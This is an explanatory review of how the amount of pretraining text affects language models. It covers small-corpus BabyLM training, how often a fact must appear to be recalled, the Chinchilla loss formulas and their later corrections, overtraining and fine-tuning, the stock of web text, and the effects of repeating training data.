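A person takes in roughly 100 million words before adulthood, so researchers often use that amount to compare models with human learners. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) trained LTG-BERT, an improved BERT design, on the 100-million-word British National Corpus and on an equally large random sample of Wikipedia and books. The compilers of the British National Corpus designed it to represent late 20th-century British English. About 90 percent of it is writing, and the rest is transcribed speech.

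| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | Average of four GLUE tasks | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Wikipedia and books, 3 billion words | 83.6 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| LTG-BERT | Wikipedia and books, 100 million words | 84.2 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| LTG-BERT | British National Corpus, 100 million words | 85.1 | 88.2 | 83.4 |
| LTG-BERT, hiding spans of text | British National Corpus, 100 million words | 85.1 | 89.2 | 84.2 |

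The best small-corpus model matched or beat BERT with a thirtieth of the text. But it also had a better design, so we can't conclude that BERT gained nothing from the other 2.9 billion words. The middle two rows are a fairer test of the corpus because only the text differs. Careful curation added 0.9 points on MNLI and 1.4 on BLiMP, but the gain in the GLUE average was within the variation between fine-tuning runs.

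Training on less text did not reduce computation. LTG-BERT processed as many training tokens as BERT, making about 1,000 passes over its corpus. Half as many passes worked about equally well, but a quarter as many lowered the scores. Samuel and colleagues warn that they mainly tested linguistic knowledge and that their conclusions may not apply to general knowledge.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' corpus includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. In the 2024 edition, models trained with more passes over their text did better, which favoured teams with more computing power. For 2025 the organisers therefore limited training to 1 billion words in total, counting repeats, or 100 million in the smaller track.

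*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the model's architecture or training objective. For example, the winner of the smaller track's language tasks was a BERT-style model that adjusted which words it hid as training went on (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). Curriculum learning, which presents text in a planned order such as easy to hard, was the most popular approach but less effective. Its effectiveness may depend on the language or the setup, since *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists a curriculum-trained model among the top entries from its 18 teams. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced that the main competition is also adding other languages.

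The BabyLM models trained on these small corpora could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. The organisers had wanted to replace fine-tuning with prompting so that evaluation would take less compute, but this weakness prevented it. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The 2025 rules capped training below that amount, so the obstacle may be the limit on training length as much as the size of the corpus.

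### Why facts need more text

A grammatical rule applies to many sentences, so even a small corpus contains plenty of examples. A pattern that occurs once in every hundred tokens appears about 100,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A fact appears only where somebody has written it down, so a small corpus may not include it.

A fact that appears once per billion tokens on average would appear about once in a corpus of 1 billion tokens, about 100 times in a corpus of 100 billion, and about 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 trillion. If the appearances are random, the smallest corpus has a 37 percent chance of not containing the fact at all, and in that case repeating the corpus would not supply it. These counts assume that the larger corpora have the same mix of text, since even 10 trillion tokens of recipes would contain few mentions of medieval law.

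The number of appearances a model needs is a separate question. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and asked them to choose the correct answer to factual questions. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mention both of its parts, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing". Then they fitted a formula for the probability of a correct answer after x appearances:

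probability = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α is larger for models that learn more from each appearance of a fact. It was 0.120 for the best of the eight models, a Llama-style model with 360 million parameters. With that exponent, the formula gives a 19 percent chance of a correct answer after one appearance, 49 percent after 100 and 71 percent after 10,000. The formula probably underestimates accuracy on common facts. It gives 62 percent at 1,024 appearances, but the model correctly answered 85 percent of the questions about facts that appeared at least that often.

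### How recall varies with frequency in existing text

Christoph and colleagues compared two transformers (GPT-2 and Llama) and two newer designs that process text sequentially (xLSTM and Mamba2). They trained each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. "Rare" in the table means fewer than 1,024 appearances.

| Architecture | Rare facts, smaller model | Rare facts, larger model | Frequent facts, smaller model | Frequent facts, larger model |
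|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

The larger version of every architecture did better on rare facts, but on frequent facts the larger version did better in two architectures and worse in two. Llama led on rare facts at both sizes. Since every model was trained on the same text, these differences come from the models. The link between frequency and performance is only a correlation, because nobody changed how often a fact appeared. Common facts may also be easier for other reasons, such as being predictable from related facts.

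Models trained on much larger corpora also differ most from those trained on smaller ones on rare facts. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, for up to six epochs, and compared them with public models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The last column covers questions whose subject and answer often appear together.

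| Model | All questions | Frequent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

OLMo-2 correctly answered nearly twice as many questions overall as LMEnt, but its lead was proportionally much smaller on frequent pairs. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of LMEnt's shortfall against OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 to rare facts. The comparison is confounded because the models also differ in design and training length, and because Wikipedia is unusually good preparation for PopQA.

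The researchers also recorded which training steps mentioned each entity. Models learned frequent facts more during training but also forgot them more, so the effects of additional appearances do not simply add up. Models also learned facts better from text that named the people or things involved than from text that referred to them by pronouns or descriptions.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references were real. Each answer received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

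quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a score of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

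Model size alone explained 42 percent of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explained another 18 percent. The same pattern appeared outside the 16 models used for the fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, and for topics this rare they recommend letting the model look up sources instead.

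This study is correlational too. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so they used the number of published works on a topic to estimate how often it appears in the training text. That number also affects how hard the test is. When a topic has only 32 papers, there are few correct answers to a request for ten references, so part of the gap may be unrelated to training.

### Experiments that changed the text

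Researchers can show that frequency causes a difference only by changing the text and retraining the model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but the corpus mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the more frequent name will get the question wrong.

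Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of web text mixed with sentences that state correct comparisons. At each stage of training, they checked whether how often each name was mentioned, the order of the names or the true values best predicted the model's choices. The models first favoured the more frequent name, then the name in a particular position in the question, and finally, in some runs, learned to compare the values.

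The share of comparison sentences in the corpus determined whether a model reached the last stage. When there were none, or when they made up 0.01 percent of the corpus (about 110,000 tokens), the model never reached it. At 0.1 percent, it learned the task after going through both shortcuts. At 1 percent, it skipped the position shortcut. The total amount of text was the same each time, so the added sentences caused the difference. They used the same wording as the test, so ordinary text would probably teach the task less efficiently.

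In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues made the names appear about equally often. This weakened the models' early preference for familiar names, and they learned the task sooner. The result is good evidence that uneven frequencies encourage the shortcut, but it is harder to interpret than the first experiment's result because choosing passages with rarer names also changes the topics.

They then examined saved copies of OLMo-2 models, which had trained on natural text, and found that the shortcuts appeared in the same order. On the country-size question, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare, while the 13-billion model began to after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Nobody altered these models' training text, so these results cannot confirm that frequency has the same causal effect at that scale.

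How a corpus expresses a piece of knowledge can matter, as well as how often it appears. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studied knowledge about categories, such as "airplanes are fast". A model that has learned this correctly should still predict that a red airplane is fast, but should be less confident that one with a broken engine is. The paper tested 199 such associations on models with 14 million to 32 billion parameters.

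Larger Pythia models were better at ignoring irrelevant details, with the pass rate rising from 71 percent for the smallest model to 96 percent for the one with 2.8 billion parameters. But they were worse at raising their confidence when a detail, such as a strong engine, supported the association. On that test, the pass rate fell from 82 percent for the smallest model to about 50 percent, which is chance, for the largest. These results compare model sizes, so they do not show whether a larger corpus would help.

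The models tended to learn an association better when their training text often gave supporting details with it, and worse when the text stated it as a bare rule. These correlations were weak, and most were not statistically significant, so Mun and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They invented two categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast, and added text about them to a corpus of simple stories. They trained a 68-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus, changing only how the added text expressed the associations.

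A mixture of plain statements, individual examples, exceptions and explanatory contexts gave the best overall pass rate, 51 percent, compared with 47 percent for plain repetition and about 41 percent for exceptions alone. Repetition taught the basic association well, and the model trained on it kept the association 90 percent of the time when a sentence included an irrelevant detail. But supporting details raised that model's confidence in only 3 percent of cases. The experiment is causal evidence that varied expression helps, though the advantage over repetition is only four points and comes from two invented categories in a very small model. The reported margins of error reflect differences between saved copies from the same training runs, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

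## How quickly do the returns to more text diminish?

Each tenfold increase in new training text lowers a model's loss by about half as much as the tenfold increase before it. Task scores often keep rising with more text, but they follow the loss less regularly. In one well-studied case, a small model pretrained for longer did worse after fine-tuning.

### The formula for loss

The usual way to estimate these returns is a formula from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 GPT-style models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. No run completed a full epoch, so training tokens and unique tokens were practically the same. The team fitted this formula to the final losses:

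loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The three terms stand for three sources of error:

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She went to the", many words make sense.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. More text does not reduce it.
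- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having read a limited amount of text. It shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponent β determines how fast the returns diminish. Ten times as much text divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the parameter term is 406.4/(10⁹)^0.34, or 0.354, regardless of the amount of training text. With 20 billion tokens, the data term is 410.7/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.28, or 0.536, and the total loss is 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58. The table continues the calculation, and its last two columns use corrected constants from 2024.

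| Training tokens | Data term (2022) | Loss (2022) | Data term (corrected) | Loss (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.536 | 2.58 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 200 billion | 0.281 | 2.33 | 0.153 | 2.33 |
| 2 trillion | 0.148 | 2.19 | 0.066 | 2.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.17 |

With the 2022 constants, a tenfold increase from 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.25, and a second tenfold increase lowers it by 0.13. The second increase adds 1.8 trillion tokens and the first only 180 billion, so each token added in the second lowers the loss by about a nineteenth as much on average. Together, the two increases lower the loss from 2.58 to 2.19. These losses use natural logarithms, so the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 7.6 percent to 11.2 percent.

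The corrected constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Lacking the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The 2022 constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical corpus. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best values.

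The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, ten times as much text divides the data term by 2.3, so the returns diminish somewhat faster than under the 2022 constants. B is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, but the standard error of β is only 0.02.

The constants also depend on the text and the tokenizer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to models trained on C4 and gets 0.353 for both exponents. On that corpus, each tenfold increase in text divides the data term by about 2.25.

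The row for 2 trillion tokens is an extrapolation, since Hoffmann's longest runs stopped at about 500 billion, and it is probably too optimistic. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found that loss formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ratios.

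### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. This table compares three such options, each of which takes 1.2 × 10²² operations to train.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (2022) | Loss (corrected) |
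|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.30 | 2.24 |

The small model has too few parameters to make good use of its text, and the large one is trained on too little text. Substituting C/(6N) for D, where C is the compute, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best division, at which α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), a result that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives. If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes with compute. With the corrected constants, it falls by only 16 percent when compute grows a thousandfold.

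Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best division of compute between model size and amount of text in two ways that did not use the formula. In one, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed levels of compute and found the size with the lowest loss at each. Both methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The published formula gave about 70 for a model the size of their largest, which was one sign that its constants were wrong. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

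This rule contradicted an earlier one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had studied models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. For models large enough that size was not the limit, they found:

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 20 percent. The formula has no equivalent of E, so with enough text it would predict a loss near zero. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten before then.

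"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 Chinchilla rule, both should grow about 3.2 times. Developers followed the 2020 advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

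To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also had lower bits per byte on all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection, although its larger corpus may have included more of that test text.

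The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla was also trained with a newer optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer. In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, the team trained one model of the size that each rule recommends for 10²¹ operations. The model with 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion.

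### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 experiments had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one part of the method at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and two web corpora. The table shows the exponent for parameters, where 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow equally. (Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text in each update.)

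| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The decay in the learning-rate schedule turned out to matter little. The warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, mattered more. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was too long for the small ones. They had to train on more text than they needed just to complete the warmup, so the best number of tokens looked high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased.

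In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference to the 2020 team's decision to leave embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study using the 2020 study's counting method and small scale, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones. The two explanations overlap, and both support the 2022 rule. Hoffmann and colleagues also found nearly equal growth in model size and training data when they repeated their analysis on C4 and on GitHub code.

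### Why developers now train on far more text

Few developers follow the 2022 rule today. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports the ratio of training tokens to parameters for 257 released models.

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

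The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining stage, which is fairly typical for a model of its size. Researchers call such models "overtrained", meaning that they were trained on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. The term does not imply that they memorised the text or that something went wrong.

The reason is the compute needed to run the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A trained model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it.

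With the corrected constants, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens reaches the same loss, 2.13, as the model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 25 percent more computation, or 1.5 × 10²² operations in total. But it uses 10 billion fewer operations for each token it later processes, so it makes up for the extra training computation after 300 billion tokens, or 300 million requests of 1,000 tokens each. Sardana and colleagues generalized this calculation and recommended that anyone expecting around a billion requests train a smaller model for longer.

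The advantage of training a small model on more text may be greater when the model attempts each question several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the calculation to repeated attempts, which improve a model's results but multiply the computation needed to use it. A small model can make more attempts with the same amount of computation.

The high ratios are therefore weak evidence about how much extra text lowers the loss. A developer may accept a small reduction in loss from the last trillion tokens because the alternative, a larger model, would cost more to run.

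### From loss to task scores

The formulas and the 20-to-1 rule are about loss. Chinchilla's MMLU score is evidence about performance on tasks, but it comes from a comparison of only two large models. To predict how much additional text will improve task scores, a developer also needs to know how those scores depend on loss.

Some researchers had found a simple relationship, in which scores lie on a straight line once the loss has been transformed:

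score = a · e^(c · loss) + b

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines the data from one such study task by task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, followed the line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or stayed flat and then jumped. Models still improved on some of these 28 tasks, but without a smooth trend that a developer could extrapolate.

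The trends also changed with details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the study with a second one that shared ten of its tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The two studies differed in model design and in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss can also reverse which of two corpora looks better.

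A team at Apple disputed the conclusion that task scores are unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute, with the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20:

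−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A and α differ from task to task.

This formula can produce both accelerating and diminishing returns. Suppose a certain increase in compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. Repeating that increase would raise Q from 0.4 percent to 6, 25, 50, 71 and then 84 percent. The gains grow at first and shrink later, even though the formula is smooth throughout. A sudden rise in a model's score may therefore just be the steep part of the curve.

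Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and text:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula drops E from the 2022 formula, on the assumption that a good enough model could answer every question. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average. Under this formula, the contribution of text to accuracy diminishes in the same way as its contribution to loss.

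The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The Apple team held the mixture of text fixed within each fit and chose twelve popular benchmarks. When fitting accuracy to compute, it also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This removes the flat stretch before a jump, one of the patterns Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular. Together, the results suggest that a developer can forecast accuracy on a familiar benchmark within one training setup, once small models score above chance. They give much less reason to expect steady improvement on an arbitrary task. A sevenfold extrapolation is also short compared with the growth in compute between small trial models and the largest commercial ones.

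### When longer pretraining leads to a worse fine-tuned model

Most of the irregular results above come from models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds another way for extra pretraining text to be wasted or even do harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies saved at different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

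Before fine-tuning, copies of the model improved steadily with more text. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It was also up to 3 percent worse at following instructions, about the same as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were small.

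They did not find the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model might show it at around 20 trillion tokens, but none of these studies tested that.

Springer and colleagues explain the decline by a growing sensitivity to change. Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters, which damages some of what it learned in pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

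increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Curvature, or sharpness, measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their pretrained values. If two models move the same distance and one has twice the curvature, its loss rises twice as much. Longer pretraining lowers the starting loss but seems to increase the curvature. Early on, the drop in starting loss is the larger effect, but once the increase in curvature outweighs it, more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

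The evidence from OLMo-1B is confounded because all the copies came from one run, and the learning rate fell during it. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added equal amounts of random noise to the parameters, the models with more pretraining were damaged more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Lower fine-tuning rates postponed the decline, but could prevent the model from learning the new task well.

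These controlled runs are good evidence that longer training can increase sensitivity in very small models, but they measured loss on web text and on the fine-tuning data. The evidence that users would get a less capable model comes from the saved copies of larger models, where the learning rate was not controlled.

Several papers from 2026 examine the role of that learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sensitivity in saved copies of five models. For two of them, SmolLM3 and Apertus, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and decayed rapidly at the end. Sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply as it decayed. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining,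 but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Learning-rate decay probably does not fully explain the greater sensitivity. All of Springer's small models ended training with a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But the longer runs also made more updates at low learning rates, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of decay from the effect of more tokens.

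Changing the schedule does seem to help. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without the decay, and reports that those without it perform better after supervised fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues, who include Springer and two other co-authors of the 2025 paper, found that a shorter decay and a higher peak learning rate both reduced the damage. So did an optimiser designed to find parameters with low curvature. They used it for 50 billion tokens on a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion, which made the drop in its benchmark scores after fine-tuning on mathematics 31 percent smaller. Some of these changes made the pretrained model itself slightly worse, so a developer who chooses a training method by its pretraining loss could easily reject them.

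The decline also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with two sets of instruction data and saw the decline again with ordinary fine-tuning. They then mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, either throughout or only at the start, phasing it out gradually. Both methods reduced the decline. With the gradual transition, scores held steady or rose as pretraining got longer, and the best result on one of the two datasets came from the copy pretrained on the most text.

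## What happens when a developer runs out of new text?

Developers who run out of new text usually train on the old text again. In most experiments, a second pass is nearly as useful as new text. Later passes help less, and too many make the model worse, although developers can delay this by changing how they train. They can also have a language model write more text, but researchers disagree about how much that helps large models.

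### How much text exists

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate how much public text people have written. Their current figures are from a 2024 revision. For the part of the web that search engines cover, they multiplied the number of pages (about 250 billion) by the average amount of text per page (about 7,000 bytes) and counted one token for every four bytes. That gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they allow for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate is 510 trillion.

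| Body of text | Tokens, median estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Web pages in search engines | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

The disclosed training runs used far less text than these totals. Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens are about a tenth of the Common Crawl estimate, and the 30 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 are less than a quarter of it.

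However, much of the web is poor training text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of the web's text after removing duplicates. The Olmo 3 team was stricter and kept only 8.14 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl. A developer with the same standards could not get 30 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. They found that the corpora of notable models had grown 2.4 times a year, but they expect the web to grow by at most 10 percent a year. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 had kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would have reached 58 trillion by 2026. That is about twice what Microsoft reports, so either growth has slowed or companies keep the largest corpora secret.

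Some kinds of text are already scarce, and the Olmo 3 mix repeats its code and mathematics several times. Strict quality filters shrink the supply further.

The remaining sources of human text are hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would violate users' privacy. Developers could in principle pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

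### What the first experiments on repetition found

In 2019, Google's T5 team trained copies of one model on smaller and smaller corpora. Each copy trained on about 34 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, so training on the smallest corpus repeated it more than 4,000 times.

| Unique tokens | Passes | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 1 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
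| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |

Training T5 for 64 passes over the same text did little or no harm, 256 passes did a little, and 1,024 lowered its scores by between 4 and 7 points. T5 probably tolerated repetition unusually well, because its training program hides different words on each pass, so the model has to solve a new problem each time it sees a sentence. A GPT-style model has to predict the same next word after the same beginning on every pass, which makes memorizing easier. Fine-tuning may also have hidden some of the damage from repetition.

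Muennighoff and colleagues studied GPT-style models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

equivalent new tokens = U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R\* is a constant, fitted at about 15.4, that determines how fast repeated text loses its value. The result replaces the number of training tokens in the 2022 loss formula.

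Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens and trains a model on them for four epochs, which means three repeats. The model reads 400 billion tokens, which help it as much as 100 billion × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 373 billion, new tokens would. That is only 7 percent less than if all 400 billion were new. Over 40 epochs, the model reads 4 trillion tokens but gains only as much as it would from 1.52 trillion new ones. With unlimited repetition, the equivalent amount of new text would still not exceed 1.64 trillion tokens.

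This result led to the common advice that a developer can repeat a corpus up to four times with almost no harm to the model. The formula assumes that R\* is the same for every model and that another pass never makes a model worse. Studies from 2025 and 2026 contradict both assumptions.

### When another pass makes the model worse

A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorize it. Its predictions keep improving on that text but get worse on other text, which researchers call overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, observed this in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. They also point out that, before fitting its formula, the 2023 team removed most of the runs that had overfitted.

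Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to the 2022 loss formula. The simplest version is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U · (1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

N is the number of parameters. The third term counts each repeated token as if it were new, and the last term is a penalty that reduces that benefit. The penalty is larger for a larger model, a smaller corpus or more repeats. P was about 0.023 in the main experiments, which used models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs.

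Here is what the published constants give for a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 100 million tokens.

| Epochs | Loss from limited text | Penalty for repetition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.44 |

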